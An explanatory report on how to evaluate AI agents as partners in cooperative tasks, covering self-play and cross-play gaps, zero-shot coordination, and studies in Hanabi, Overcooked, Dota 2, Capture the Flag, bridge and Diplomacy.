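# How to evaluate AI as a partner in collaborative tasks, up to human and superhuman level

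## Cooperative games, partners and conventions

This report is about evaluating AI systems that share a task with a partner, usually a person, where the two succeed or fail together. Examples are a robot that hands parts to a worker and a program that writes software with a colleague. Researchers more often test an AI system alone, on exam questions or programming problems, or against an opponent, as in chess and Go. In this report, the candidate agent is the AI system being evaluated, and the reference partner is the human whose place it takes and whose results it is compared with. The reference partner can be a novice, an expert or a regular teammate.

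Much of the method for evaluating AI partners comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Its researchers worked largely on games, and much of the field's vocabulary still comes from a few of them.

### One reward, several players

The standard description of a fully cooperative task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of a set of players and a state, meaning everything that is true of the task at one moment. At each time step every player receives an observation, which may show only part of the state, and chooses an action. The actions jointly change the state, possibly with some element of chance, and produce one reward that all the players share. A player's policy is its rule for choosing an action, given what it has seen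 and done so far. For two players with policies π₁ and π₂, the expected return is

J(π₁, π₂) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where rₜ is the shared reward at step t, E is the average over chance, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. In practice an evaluator estimates J by averaging the team's score over many games.

J takes two policies, so a candidate agent can only have a cooperative score with a particular partner. An evaluator who reports a single number has already chosen that partner.

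This matters much less in competitive two-player zero-sum games, where whatever one side gains the other loses. An optimal strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent, and the opponent cannot gain by departing from optimal play. A game may have several optimal strategies, but *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) points out that they are interchangeable, so each side can pick one without knowing which the other has picked. A poker program that has come close to optimal play by playing against copies of itself should therefore hold up against people it has never faced.

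Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, use two small decision trees to show that assuming the other player will play perfectly can be harmless in competition but ruinous in cooperation. In the competitive tree, the program goes right, where a perfect reply from the person would leave it with 3 points. The person blunders and the program gets 7. In the cooperative tree, both players are trying to maximize the same score. The program goes left because the best outcome, worth 8, lies there, but reaching it depends on the person's next move. The person takes the wrong branch and the team gets 1, the lowest result available.

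### Two codes that do not mix

Two cooperative players can also fail without either making a mistake. Suppose a sender sees which of two boxes, left or right, holds a prize, and can light either a red lamp or a green one. A receiver sees the lamp but not the prize, and opens one box. The team scores 10 points if that box holds the prize and 0 if it doesn't. Team A practises until red means left and green means right. Team B practises separately and settles on the reverse. Each team now scores 10 every time. But if A's sender plays with B's receiver, they always score 0, because the sender lights the red lamp when the prize is on the left and the receiver takes red to mean right.

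| | Receiver from team A | Receiver from team B |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender from team A** | 10 | 0 |
| **Sender from team B** | 0 | 10 |

A receiver who ignored the lamp and guessed would average 5, which is better than two expert players from different teams do together.

Each code is a convention, an arbitrary way of acting or signalling that works only if both partners follow it. The table also shows the field's two basic measurements. Self-play (SP) means training or testing an agent with copies of itself, or with the partner it trained with. Its scores are on the diagonal. Cross-play (XP) means testing an agent with partners that trained separately from it. Its scores are off the diagonal. The SP-XP gap is the average self-play score minus the average cross-play score, here 10 − 0 = 10. The gap depends on which agents are tested as well as on the task. If many teams each chose one of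 the two codes at random, about half of the pairs drawn from different teams would match, and the gap would be near 5.

A best response is the policy that scores highest with a given partner or group of partners. A's receiver is a best response to A's sender, but it gets the lowest score of any policy with B's sender. If the sender is equally likely to come from either team, every receiver averages 5 in a single game. Over repeated games with the same sender, the receiver can do much better because it can learn from the first result which code the sender uses.

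*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes clashing conventions from two other causes of a gap. Training may have stopped at a poor strategy, or the strategy may be brittle and break down when a partner's slightly different timing or route leads to a situation that never came up in training. An evaluator cannot tell from the gap alone which of these causes is at work.

### Meeting a stranger

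Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination*, imagine several designers building agents for the same cooperative task. The designers may agree beforehand on a training method, but not on the strategies it produces. Each then trains an agent separately with that method. Zero-shot coordination (ZSC) is coordination between these agents the first time they work together.

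Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers, out of sight of each other, and score 1 point if they choose the same one. If the levers can't be told apart, strangers match one time in ten. If one lever is worth only 0.9 points, strangers who pick among the nine better levers average 0.11 points, while strangers who both choose the 0.9 lever score 0.9 every time. Agents trained by ordinary self-play settled on one of the better levers, scored 1.0 with their training partners, and failed entirely with agents from other training runs. Other-play, the method Hu and colleagues propose, shuffles the interchangeable labels between partners during training, so that a private agreement on "lever four" doesn't help. Agents trained this way all chose the 0.9 lever, so a ranking by self-play score would place them below the ordinary agents even though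 they are better partners for agents from other training runs.

Ad hoc teamwork is the broader problem of working without prior agreement with unfamiliar partners of any origin, including people. Researchers commonly expect the agent to learn about its partner during play, and Bard and colleagues recommend first showing the agent ten sample games played by its future teammates. People are not produced by the agent's training method, so a test with people is strictly a test of ad hoc teamwork, though papers on zero-shot coordination often use that term loosely to include such tests.

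Cross-play can serve as a quick screen. Hu and colleagues argue that if separate runs of one method cannot coordinate with each other, they are unlikely to coordinate with agents from a different process, let alone with humans. That seems right, but it doesn't justify inferring from good cross-play that a method will play well with people, and their own results in Hanabi are a reason to be cautious about that inference.

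### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's hand except their own.

On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in one partner's hand. This uses one of the team's eight hint tokens, and discarding a card recovers one. If a played card is the next in its colour, it joins that colour's stack. Otherwise the team loses one of its three lives. Completing a stack also recovers a token. The game ends when all the stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when everyone has had one last turn after the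 deck runs out. The team scores a point for each card in the stacks, up to a maximum of 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores zero.

Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to fully identify the 25 cards it needs. Players therefore use hints to convey more than their literal content. If someone points out that a single card is red, the holder may infer that it is worth playing now, since the hint would otherwise be wasted. Human beginners work this out in their first game. Trained agents develop their own codes, which differ between training runs. In one run, a colour hint meant that the partner could probably discard their fourth card, while in another the choice of colour indicated which card to play.

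Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with a strong self-play method, varying the network design and the random seed. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play but only 2.52 in cross-play. Adding other-play to the training raised the cross-play average to 15.32 and left the self-play average almost unchanged at 23.93.

They then recruited 20 people from a board game club, familiar with Hanabi but not experts, to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. The people averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The self-play agent did well with similar partners, scoring 23.99 with itself and 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. It had therefore passed a narrow form of the cross-play screen, but its score still fell by more than half with people. The sample is small, and Hu and colleagues call the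 results preliminary. Their scoring also let teams keep their points after losing all three lives, which happened in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. Under the published rules, which score those games as zero, the two averages could not have exceeded 13.75 and 3.75. Anyone comparing Hanabi scores from different papers needs to check how each paper scored such games.

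### Overcooked-AI and the first study with people

Overcooked is a commercial video game in which players run a kitchen together. Carroll and colleagues built Overcooked-AI, a simplified version for research, with two cooks on a small grid. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. At every step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. A test game normally lasts 400 steps. Unlike Hanabi, the game has no hidden cards. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so each has to guess only what the other will do next.

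There are five fixed kitchens. The scores below come from ten agents that Gessler and colleagues trained separately by self-play in each kitchen.

| Kitchen | Main difficulty | SP | XP | SP-XP gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Avoiding collisions in a tight space | 259 | 257 | 2 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Dividing the work to suit each cook's position | 278 | 278 | 0 |
| Coordination Ring | Agreeing on a direction around a loop | 214 | 96 | 118 |
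| Forced Coordination | Passing items, since neither cook can finish a soup alone | 199 | 138 | 61 |
| Counter Circuit | Handing onions over a counter instead of carrying them round | 163 | 59 | 104 |

In the first two kitchens, performance is nearly the same with a familiar partner as with an unfamiliar one. Gessler and colleagues attribute most of the performance gap in the other kitchens to unfamiliar situations rather than to conventions.

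Carroll and colleagues made the game to test whether an agent that had learned from human play would work better with people than one that had learned only from other agents. They first recorded pairs of people playing together online and kept 12 to 17 games per kitchen. They then used behavioural cloning (BC), which trains a model to predict and copy recorded human actions. The model takes in a description of the kitchen at one moment and gives a probability for each of the six possible actions. The resulting models were crude copies that sometimes got stuck, and a hand-written rule then made them take a random action. They scored well below an average person in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. The researchers used half of the recordings to build a model for use in training, and the other half to build a human proxy, a model that stands in for a person as a test partner.

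Three kinds of agent then played with people. The first had trained by self-play. The second came from population-based training, in which a small group of agents train in pairs and altered copies of the best replace the worst. The third had trained with the cloned human model as its partner, which makes it roughly a best response to that model. When paired with the human proxy, the first two agents scored far below their self-play scores and struggled to do even as well as the cloned model did as the proxy's partner. The third agent did much better.

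The difference was smaller with real people. Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 participants, assigned each one kind of agent, and had them play with it in all five kitchens. The human-trained agent earned the highest average reward in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other two agents in the remaining kitchens. Across all the kitchens, the kind of agent significantly affected reward (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01), and the human-trained agent earned more than both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained one (p < .01).

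In some kitchens it also earned more than pairs of people did. Vitalab (2019), a research group that summarised the paper, counts five such cases among ten configurations (each kitchen has two starting positions). This is weak evidence of human-level partnership. Carroll and colleagues included the human pairs only for information, and took their scores from the first 400 steps of much longer games recorded earlier. They also did not randomly assign participants to a human or an AI partner.

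The advantage over self-play is also less secure than it appears in the main results. The participants knew that their partner was an AI agent, and many watched it or got in its way instead of cooking, perhaps to see where it would fail. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games before the main analysis. The appendix of *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* reports that with the uncooperative games included, the human-trained agent still beat the population-trained one, but its lead over the self-play agent was not quite statistically significant (p = .06).

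Perhaps the most useful observation in the study is that participants adjusted to make up for their partners' failings. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited beside it while the person filled the bottom one. In Cramped Room, it kept to one route to the serving counter even when someone stood in the way, and people learned to keep clear. Carroll and colleagues suspect that such adjustments explain why the self-play agents did less badly with people than with the proxy, which could not adjust. If they are right, the self-play agents' scores with people were partly due to the people's adjustments.

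Later researchers changed the training more than the test. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues named the 2019 approach "behavioral cloning play" and aimed to train agents without the human recordings. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), 40 people played in Counter Circuit and in a harder variant with two possible dishes. The 73 participants in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) each played with six agents, in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring.

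## Stating what human-level or superhuman means for a partner

A claim that an AI system works with people at human level is incomplete unless it specifies the task, the people the system will work with, and the reference partner it replaces. If any of these is missing, the same results can support opposite conclusions.

Let J(a, p) be a team's expected score when partner a works with person p, and let P be the population of people that the claim covers. A partner's average value to that population is

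V(a) = E[J(a, p)], with p drawn from P

Candidate agent c is a human-level partner for P if V(c) ≥ V(r), where r is the reference partner. It is superhuman if V(c) > V(r) when r is the best human available. J depends on the task, and the task's definition has to include the scoring rule, whether the partners can talk, and whether they are strangers or have played together for years.

A stricter claim would require J(c, p) ≥ J(r, p) for every person in P, or at least for every recognisable group. An agent can do well on average and still be a worse partner than a human for a large minority of people.

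### Superhuman on a ladder

Competitive agents are easier to evaluate than collaborative ones. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players spread armies over a grid, see only the cells next to their own territory, and try to capture each other's general. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained by self-play, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. The agent then played for two months on the game's public one-on-one ladder, which matches players for rated games and ranks them by their results.

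The agent came first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games. It beat the two highest-rated humans by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. Straka and colleagues also recomputed everyone's ratings from all 173,776 ranked games of the period. They write that by "superhuman" they mean these records taken together. This is a good way to make the claim because readers can see the evidence for it and dispute it.

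Even here, the strength of the claim depends on the rating method. The agent leads under all six methods tested. In the Elo system, used in chess, a setting called K controls how quickly a rating follows recent results. When ratings reflect roughly the last 40 games, the estimated chance that some other player is rated at least as high as the agent is 0.3%. That chance rises to 25% when ratings reflect only the last ten or so.

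Partners don't fall into a single order of skill the way opponents usually do, because the best partner for an expert may be a poor one for a beginner. A rating ladder works for competitive games because a strong player is usually strong against everyone. For example, one agent won 70% of its games against people in the top rating band and 88% against those in the lowest.

Generals.io also has a two-against-two mode, in which allies win or lose together. A player who moves onto an ally's cell takes over the cell and the army on it, so an agent that is excellent on its own could easily ruin an ally's attack. Straka and colleagues released a simulator that supports team play, but all their training results are for one-on-one games, so their claim is about the agent as an opponent. They leave learning in teams to future work.

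### Choosing the comparison

In the most direct comparison, the same person plays with the candidate agent and with a human expert under the same rules, and the evaluator compares the scores. The result shows whether that person should choose the agent or the expert.

The right reference partner depends on the use. If a company plans to use an AI helper where customers now deal with a new employee, the reference partner is a novice. For someone who works with the same colleague every day, it is that colleague. "Human-level" means something different in each case, so anyone who claims it has to specify the reference partner.

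An established human team is usually a harder standard, because its members have had time to settle on conventions. It suits a claim that a person and an AI agent together can match good human teams. A fair test would give the person and the agent the same chance to practise together as the human team had. Otherwise the comparison mixes up how good a partner the agent is with how long the pair has practised.

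Evaluators sometimes take the human score from outside the evaluation itself. In 2021 the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory held a Hanabi contest in which 21 people each played two games with each of seven agents. Kantack (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, describes the winning agent, which averaged 16.5 points. Kantack compares this with an average of 17 for pairs of people on the online platform Hanab.live and concludes that agents have room to improve.

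The two numbers are close, but they come from different people playing under different conditions, and some of the online pairs may have been regular partners. The 21 contestants might have averaged well above or well below 17 if they had played with one another. Without those games, we can't tell whether the agent was a better or worse partner for them than a human would have been.

A human reference shows what people achieve, but not how much better a partner could be. To measure that, we compare the candidate agent with the best response to the person, which is the partner that gets the highest possible score with them. The difference between that maximum and the candidate's score, J(c, p), is what the team loses because the candidate is not the ideal partner. An agent can beat every human reference and still score far below the maximum, or come close to the maximum and be no better than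 a human who is also close to it.

Carroll and colleagues estimated this ceiling for Overcooked in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They trained an agent with the same human proxy they used for testing, and called its score the "gold standard". This score was lower than the scores self-play agents earned with copies of themselves, because the proxy's mistakes limit what any partner can achieve with it. An agent's score can therefore drop from its self-play level because of its partner's mistakes, not only its own.

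Nobody can measure the ceiling this way with real people, because training takes far more games than a person could play, and the person's play would change along the way. A ceiling measured with a model of people can also be badly misleading. One Hanabi agent averaged 23.19 points with the cloned human model it trained with, but only 16.73 with 56 real people.

All these comparisons are about which partner to choose. Human-AI synergy is a separate question, about whether a person and an AI agent do better together than either does alone.

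### Human experts and an AI agent as Hanabi partners

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared an AI agent with human experts in the same seat, in a study with 56 people. The agent, piKL3, builds on a model that the researchers trained to imitate human play, using about 240,000 two-player games from the website BoardGameArena.

Cloning alone tends to produce a player weaker than the people it copies. Searching ahead for the highest-scoring move makes the player stronger, but can lead it away from human conventions. Hu, Wu and colleagues balance the two with a rule that sets the probability of each action a:

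P(a) ∝ π(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

Here π(a) is the probability of action a under the human model, and Q(a) is the score the search predicts after a. The player acts much like the people in the data when λ is large, and mostly takes the action with the highest predicted score when λ is small.

The researchers used a range of values of λ to create imitation players of different strengths. They trained a best response to those players, with a penalty for actions that people would rarely take. During real games, piKL3 also searches ahead to avoid serious errors in unfamiliar positions. For comparison, the researchers trained a simpler agent as an ordinary best response to the cloned model.

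Testers were recruited through Reddit, BoardGameArena's forum, social media and Discord channels for Hanabi enthusiasts. Each tester played with piKL3, the simpler agent and a human expert, in random order and under usernames that hid which partner was which. The experts came from a well-known Discord group, and each had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. Players could not chat, and a team that lost all three lives scored zero. The testers rated their own skill.

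| Testers | Number | With a human expert | With the simpler agent | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginners | 17 | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediates | 23 | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts | 14 | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |
| All testers | 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |

Across all the testers, piKL3 averaged 2.64 points more than the human experts. Hu, Wu and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms experts when playing with a diverse group of people. But with the 14 expert testers, the human experts led by 3.85 points. The overall result depends on experts making up only a quarter of the testers.

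Suppose the agent's future partners are all intermediates or experts, and each group scores as it did in the study. If w is the share of experts, the partners' average score is 14.57(1 − w) + 23.14w with a human expert and 18.52(1 − w) + 19.29w with piKL3.

| Share of experts among the partners | With a human expert | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.57 | 18.52 |
| One quarter | 16.71 | 18.71 |
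| Half | 18.86 | 18.91 |
| Three quarters | 21.00 | 19.10 |
| All | 23.14 | 19.29 |

The two averages are equal when experts make up about 51% of the partners. If the non-experts keep the study's own mix of newcomers, beginners and intermediates, the figure is about 56%. Changing the population P, while keeping the study's games the same, is therefore enough to turn a better-than-expert partner into a worse-than-expert one.

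The groups are small and their averages uncertain, so these crossing points are rough. Hu, Wu and colleagues point out that serious players have converged on a few well-known sets of conventions, so experts can quickly work out what another expert is doing. This may explain the reversal. Such players also tend to use other sites, so the BoardGameArena data includes few of their games.

The same facts raise doubts about the reference partner. The standard two-player game is not especially popular among advanced players, and many of them play mostly with people they know, so the experts' 500 hours had only partly prepared them for this task. With beginners they averaged 9.12 on a scale from 0 to 25, and the standard error of 2.65 for 17 people implies a standard deviation of about 11 points. A spread that wide suggests that many of these games ended at zero while others went well. The experts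 may have given hints that made sense only to someone who knew the conventions, though this is only speculation.

If the agent is meant for beginners, a better reference would be someone who is good at playing with beginners, such as a patient teacher. The simpler agent's results also support using a different reference. It too beat the experts overall, and it did slightly better than piKL3 with beginners and intermediates, so an agent did not have to be especially sophisticated to outscore these experts with this group.

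In a second experiment, Hu, Wu and colleagues had expert players alternate between the two agents for up to 20 games. The players knew which agent they were playing with and earned money for every point. They averaged 22.23 points with piKL3 and 21.21 with the simpler agent, and reached the perfect score of 25 in 32% and 23% of games, respectively. These averages are much closer to the 23.14 that experts had scored with each other. But the experiment had no human partners, and two human experts might also have improved over 20 games. It therefore compares the two agents with each other but doesn't show how either would rank against a human partner.

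The evidence supports a narrower claim than "outperforms experts". In two-player Hanabi without chat, piKL3 scored higher on average than enthusiasts with over 500 hours of play when paired with first-time partners from a mixed group, one quarter of them experts, but lower than those enthusiasts when the partners were experts.

### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019, OpenAI's system OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions by two games to none. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the system then won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games against the public. Its 7,215 wins include 3,140 abandoned games.

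This is strong evidence about the AI as an opponent. Its teamwork, however, was self-play, with five copies of one policy that had nearly identical information about the game. A human teammate would be much harder to predict than the copy they replaced.

OpenAI also let people play on the same side as the system. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) claimed only that the system had a "rudimentary ability" to be a teammate with humans. The developers were surprised at how well a cooperative match worked, because they had trained the system only with copies of itself and had assumed that such a match would need dedicated training. Testers said they felt supported, learned from their AI teammates and enjoyed the games.

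That is a fair case for the modest claim, but it doesn't support a claim of human-level partnership, because the announcement doesn't compare people with AI teammates to the same people with human ones.

The conditions also limit the claim. Dota 2 had 117 heroes, but OpenAI Five supported only 17, and the developers removed items that let a player control several units at once. OpenAI had spent several weeks training the system with up to 25 heroes. Its play with the added heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players but did not improve fast enough to reach professional level before the match. With a larger pool, even the competitive claim would have been weaker at that point. The smaller pool may also exclude the heroes a human teammate plays best.

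Earlier versions had further restrictions. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) lists several that players criticised, including a ban on fighting Roshan, a powerful monster that usually takes a risky effort by the whole team to kill. The ban simplified the game but also removed an occasion for teamwork. OpenAI dropped most of the restrictions before its final matches, but kept the limit on heroes.

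### Capture the Flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) report in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* that their agents had a higher win rate than strong human players, both as teammates and as opponents. They played a version of Quake III Arena, a first-person video game, in which two teams compete to capture each other's flags.

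The researchers recruited 40 people with experience of first-person games. Each played seven games in randomly assigned teams that could include people and agents, on maps new to both. Players did not know which of the others were agents. This design is strong because neither the choice of teammate nor a player's opinion of AI could easily bias the results. But players could not communicate, so the agents were compared with human partners who were strangers and could not talk to their teammates.

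On average, a pair of agents captured 16 more flags per game than a pair of people. A person beat a pair of agents only with an agent as a teammate, and even then had a 5% probability of winning. Jaderberg and colleagues take these results to suggest that the agents can cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, including humans.

Individual strength could produce the same pattern. The researchers rated players with a version of the Elo formula that treats a team's strength as the sum of its members' ratings:

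P(blue beats red) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

D is blue's total rating minus red's. The formula has no term for how well two teammates suit each other. Suppose an agent's rating is d points higher than a person's. A mixed pair is then d points behind a pair of agents, and a pair of people is 2d points behind. If the mixed pair wins 5% of its games against two agents, its odds are 1 to 19, and d is about 510. Doubling the rating difference squares the odds, so two people would have odds of 1 to 361 against two agents, or a chance of about 0.3%. People would win occasionally with an agent as a teammate and almost never without one, even if agents cooperated no better than people.

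*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al.) raises this objection to both the Dota 2 and the Capture the Flag results. The Capture the Flag agents did have individual advantages. They took an average of 258 milliseconds to try to tag an opponent who had just appeared, compared with 559 for people, and 80% of their attempts succeeded, compared with 48%. When the agents' developers reduced their accuracy to about the human level, the agents still won more often than people did, so aim was not the whole explanation. But the remaining advantage could come from navigation or strategy rather than teamwork.

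Another test shows how much the human players had been held back by playing with strangers they could not talk to. Two professional games testers, who could talk freely, played repeatedly against a fixed pair of agents. On a single complex map, they were winning consistently after six hours, having drawn maps of the agents' preferred routes and coordinated their moves to avoid them. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of the time and drew another 6%. The agents therefore lost their advantage over people when they faced a practised pair who could talk and knew the map, although these games tested the agents as opponents, not as teammates.

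### Bridge without the bidding

In 2022 the bridge program NooK beat human champions at card play, but the match left out bidding, which is much of what makes bridge a partnership game. In ordinary bridge, two pairs first bid for the right to name the trump suit and the number of tricks they must win. Partners can't see each other's cards and may describe them only through their bids, so pairs develop elaborate bidding conventions.

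How much cooperation remains depends on the role. The declarer plays both their own cards and their partner's, so they have nobody to coordinate with. The two defenders have to cooperate, partly by signalling through the cards they choose. Success as declarer would therefore be evidence of individual skill, while success as a defender could be some evidence of skill as a partner, if the program played with an independent partner. Neither would show that the program could bid with a human.

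### Cicero

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power and try to capture territory. Only one can win, but players need allies to make progress, and they negotiate in private before revealing their moves at the same time. In 2022, researchers at Meta presented Cicero, an AI system that negotiates in ordinary English. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Cicero scored more than twice the human average in an online league and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

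The developers' result is somewhat relevant to partnership, since a player nobody trusts should struggle in a game of alliances. But a league score measures how well Cicero did for itself. Wongkamjan and colleagues investigated how much of its success came from communication.

In a first set of 180 games, versions of Cicero played only each other. Three players in each game could send messages and four could not. Messaging made little difference among these versions of Cicero. The most useful form added an estimated 0.2 supply centres (the territories that count towards victory), with an uncertainty range that included zero, while playing as France rather than Russia added 2.8.

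Cicero then played 24 games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20, but it occupied 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally skilled. It also finished with more supply centres on average than people who played the same power, for all seven powers, although the difference for Italy was tiny. Its strategic advantage looks real, but smaller than 20 wins out of 24 suggests.

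To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned moves before negotiating, and read Cicero's plans from its internal records. A program then extracted proposed moves from the messages. An attempt succeeded if the recipient made a suggested move that had not been in their original plan. People persuaded other people in 21.1% of attempts, while Cicero persuaded people in 10.9%, about half as often. Because the recipients were human in both cases, these rates compare Cicero with people in the same role.

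Cicero kept its promises better than people did. A program detected broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and in 1.5% of people's messages to each other, though only about half of the cases it flagged were correct. People still marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people.

Cicero was less persuasive but apparently more reliable, so "less cooperation" is too broad a description of these results. It may also have been less persuasive partly because people were reacting to playing with a machine. Wongkamjan and colleagues told players beforehand that AI players were present, whereas Meta's researchers had asked only afterwards whether anyone suspected one. By the end of the games, people could identify Cicero fairly well, and they also lied to it more often than to each other. A more direct test of Cicero as a partner would compare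 its allies' results with those of a human player's allies in the same position.

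## Choosing tasks that cannot be done without coordination

A high team score is weak evidence of good partnership if one player could have earned most of it alone. An evaluator can check for this by replacing the partner with one that never acts and measuring how far the score falls. Suppose an agent and its partner score 200 both in an open kitchen and in one divided by a counter. With the idle partner, the agent scores 180 in the open kitchen and 0 in the divided one. The original partner added only 20 points in the open kitchen, so a test there mostly measures how well the agent cooks. In the divided kitchen, the team earns nothing unless both players take part.

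An agent trained with a partner may wait for help that never comes when paired with an idle player, which makes the task seem to require more coordination than it does. A better measure is the score of an agent trained to do as well as it can alone. The idle player should also start out of the way, since it can stop all work by blocking a narrow corridor.

The check is just as useful when the idle player replaces the candidate agent. If a skilled person scores 180 beside an agent that does nothing, an agent that raises the team's score to 190 has contributed little. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) makes comparisons of this kind, using one cook who never moves and another who acts at random.

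A task can pass the idle-partner check without requiring the players to agree on anything. In Forced Coordination, one of the original Overcooked kitchens, neither cook can finish a soup alone, so the score is zero if either one is idle. But each cook's job is fairly obvious from what is within reach.

### The Button Game

Gessler and colleagues devised a small game in which agents fail together even though they don't need to agree on anything. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, numbered from 0. Button *a* lights bulb 2*a* for a cat and bulb 2*a* + 1 for a dog. Bob sees the bulb and guesses which animal Alice saw. The team gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. An even-numbered bulb always means a cat, so Bob can guess correctly whichever button Alice presses.

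The researchers trained ten pairs separately by self-play. An Alice who settles on button 3 lights only bulbs 6 and 7, so her Bob learns what those two mean and nothing about the others. When he is paired with an Alice who prefers button 5, he sees bulbs 10 and 11 for the first time and may guess wrong. The researchers also trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, and this Bob scored perfectly with every Alice.

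The SP-XP gap in the Button Game looks much like the one in the game with red and green lamps. More varied practice closes the Button Game gap entirely, but no amount of practice could have closed the gap in the lamp game.

### Testing the original kitchens

Gessler and colleagues then asked which kind of failure causes the gap in Overcooked. They trained ten agents per kitchen in rounds. At the start of each round, every pair of agents played some games, and the researchers saved every tenth state in a shared pool. Each agent then trained by self-play, but its practice games began from states drawn at random from the pool. The agents got used to situations that other agents' habits produce, such as an onion left on an unusual counter, without ever training with those agents. They received the same total amount of training as ordinary agents.

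| Kitchen | XP, ordinary training | XP, with added states | SP, with added states | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 257 | 255 | 259 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 276 | 277 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 198 | 269 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 193 | 200 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 59 | 140 | 184 | 44 |

(Rounding puts one of the gaps a point away from the difference between the averages.)

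Cross-play improved greatly in the three kitchens that had a large gap, and no pair failed completely any more. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the gap comes from unfamiliar situations, and that the original Overcooked is therefore unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination.

The evidence for this is strong in Forced Coordination, where the gap fell from 61 points to 8, but weaker elsewhere. In Coordination Ring the gap fell from 118 to 71, so 60% of it remained, and in Counter Circuit 42% remained.

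These percentages slightly understate the researchers' case, because the added states improved self-play too. In Coordination Ring, the self-play average rose from 214 to 269, and some agents found strategies worth about 300. If we compare the new cross-play scores with the old self-play scores, the added states closed 86% of the gap in Coordination Ring and 78% in Counter Circuit. The remaining gaps could come from incompatible habits, unequal skill, or situations that the pool still didn't cover.

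*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such habits. In Counter Circuit, one self-play agent had learned to go round the kitchen clockwise, with the cook at the top doing more of the work. Another had learned to go anticlockwise, with the cook at the bottom doing more. The two agents coordinated poorly with each other. An agent trained in many different kitchens could work with both, which suggests that the opposite directions are more like unfamiliar bulbs than like opposite lamp codes.

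In the experiment with added states, the cross-play score of 198 helps explain why ordinary agents fail, but it probably overstates how well the improved agents would do with unfamiliar partners. The pool of added states came from games between the same ten agents that later met in cross-play, so each agent had practised in the situations its test partners would create. Training from one shared pool may also have made the ten strategies more alike.

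Failures in unfamiliar situations still matter to a human partner. Gessler and colleagues tried out the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released and found that a person could get them stuck in Cramped Room, the easiest kitchen, by putting plates on several counters. Some agents stood in a corner, and others kept picking up and putting down the same onion. The original kitchens are useful for finding such problems, but a good score in them is poor evidence that an agent can reach an understanding with a partner.

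### Plans that ignore the partner

An original Overcooked kitchen starts the same way every time, and nothing in it happens by chance, so two cooks could memorise a script, such as "step 1, go left; step 2, pick up an onion", and follow it without looking at each other. A policy that uses only the time step and the player's role is called open-loop. If the start of a task and the effects of actions are fixed, some pair of open-loop policies is optimal.

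Gessler and colleagues credit this result to Ellis and colleagues, who in 2023 redesigned a popular benchmark based on the video game StarCraft II. In many of the original maps, agents could succeed by choosing actions based only on how much time had passed.

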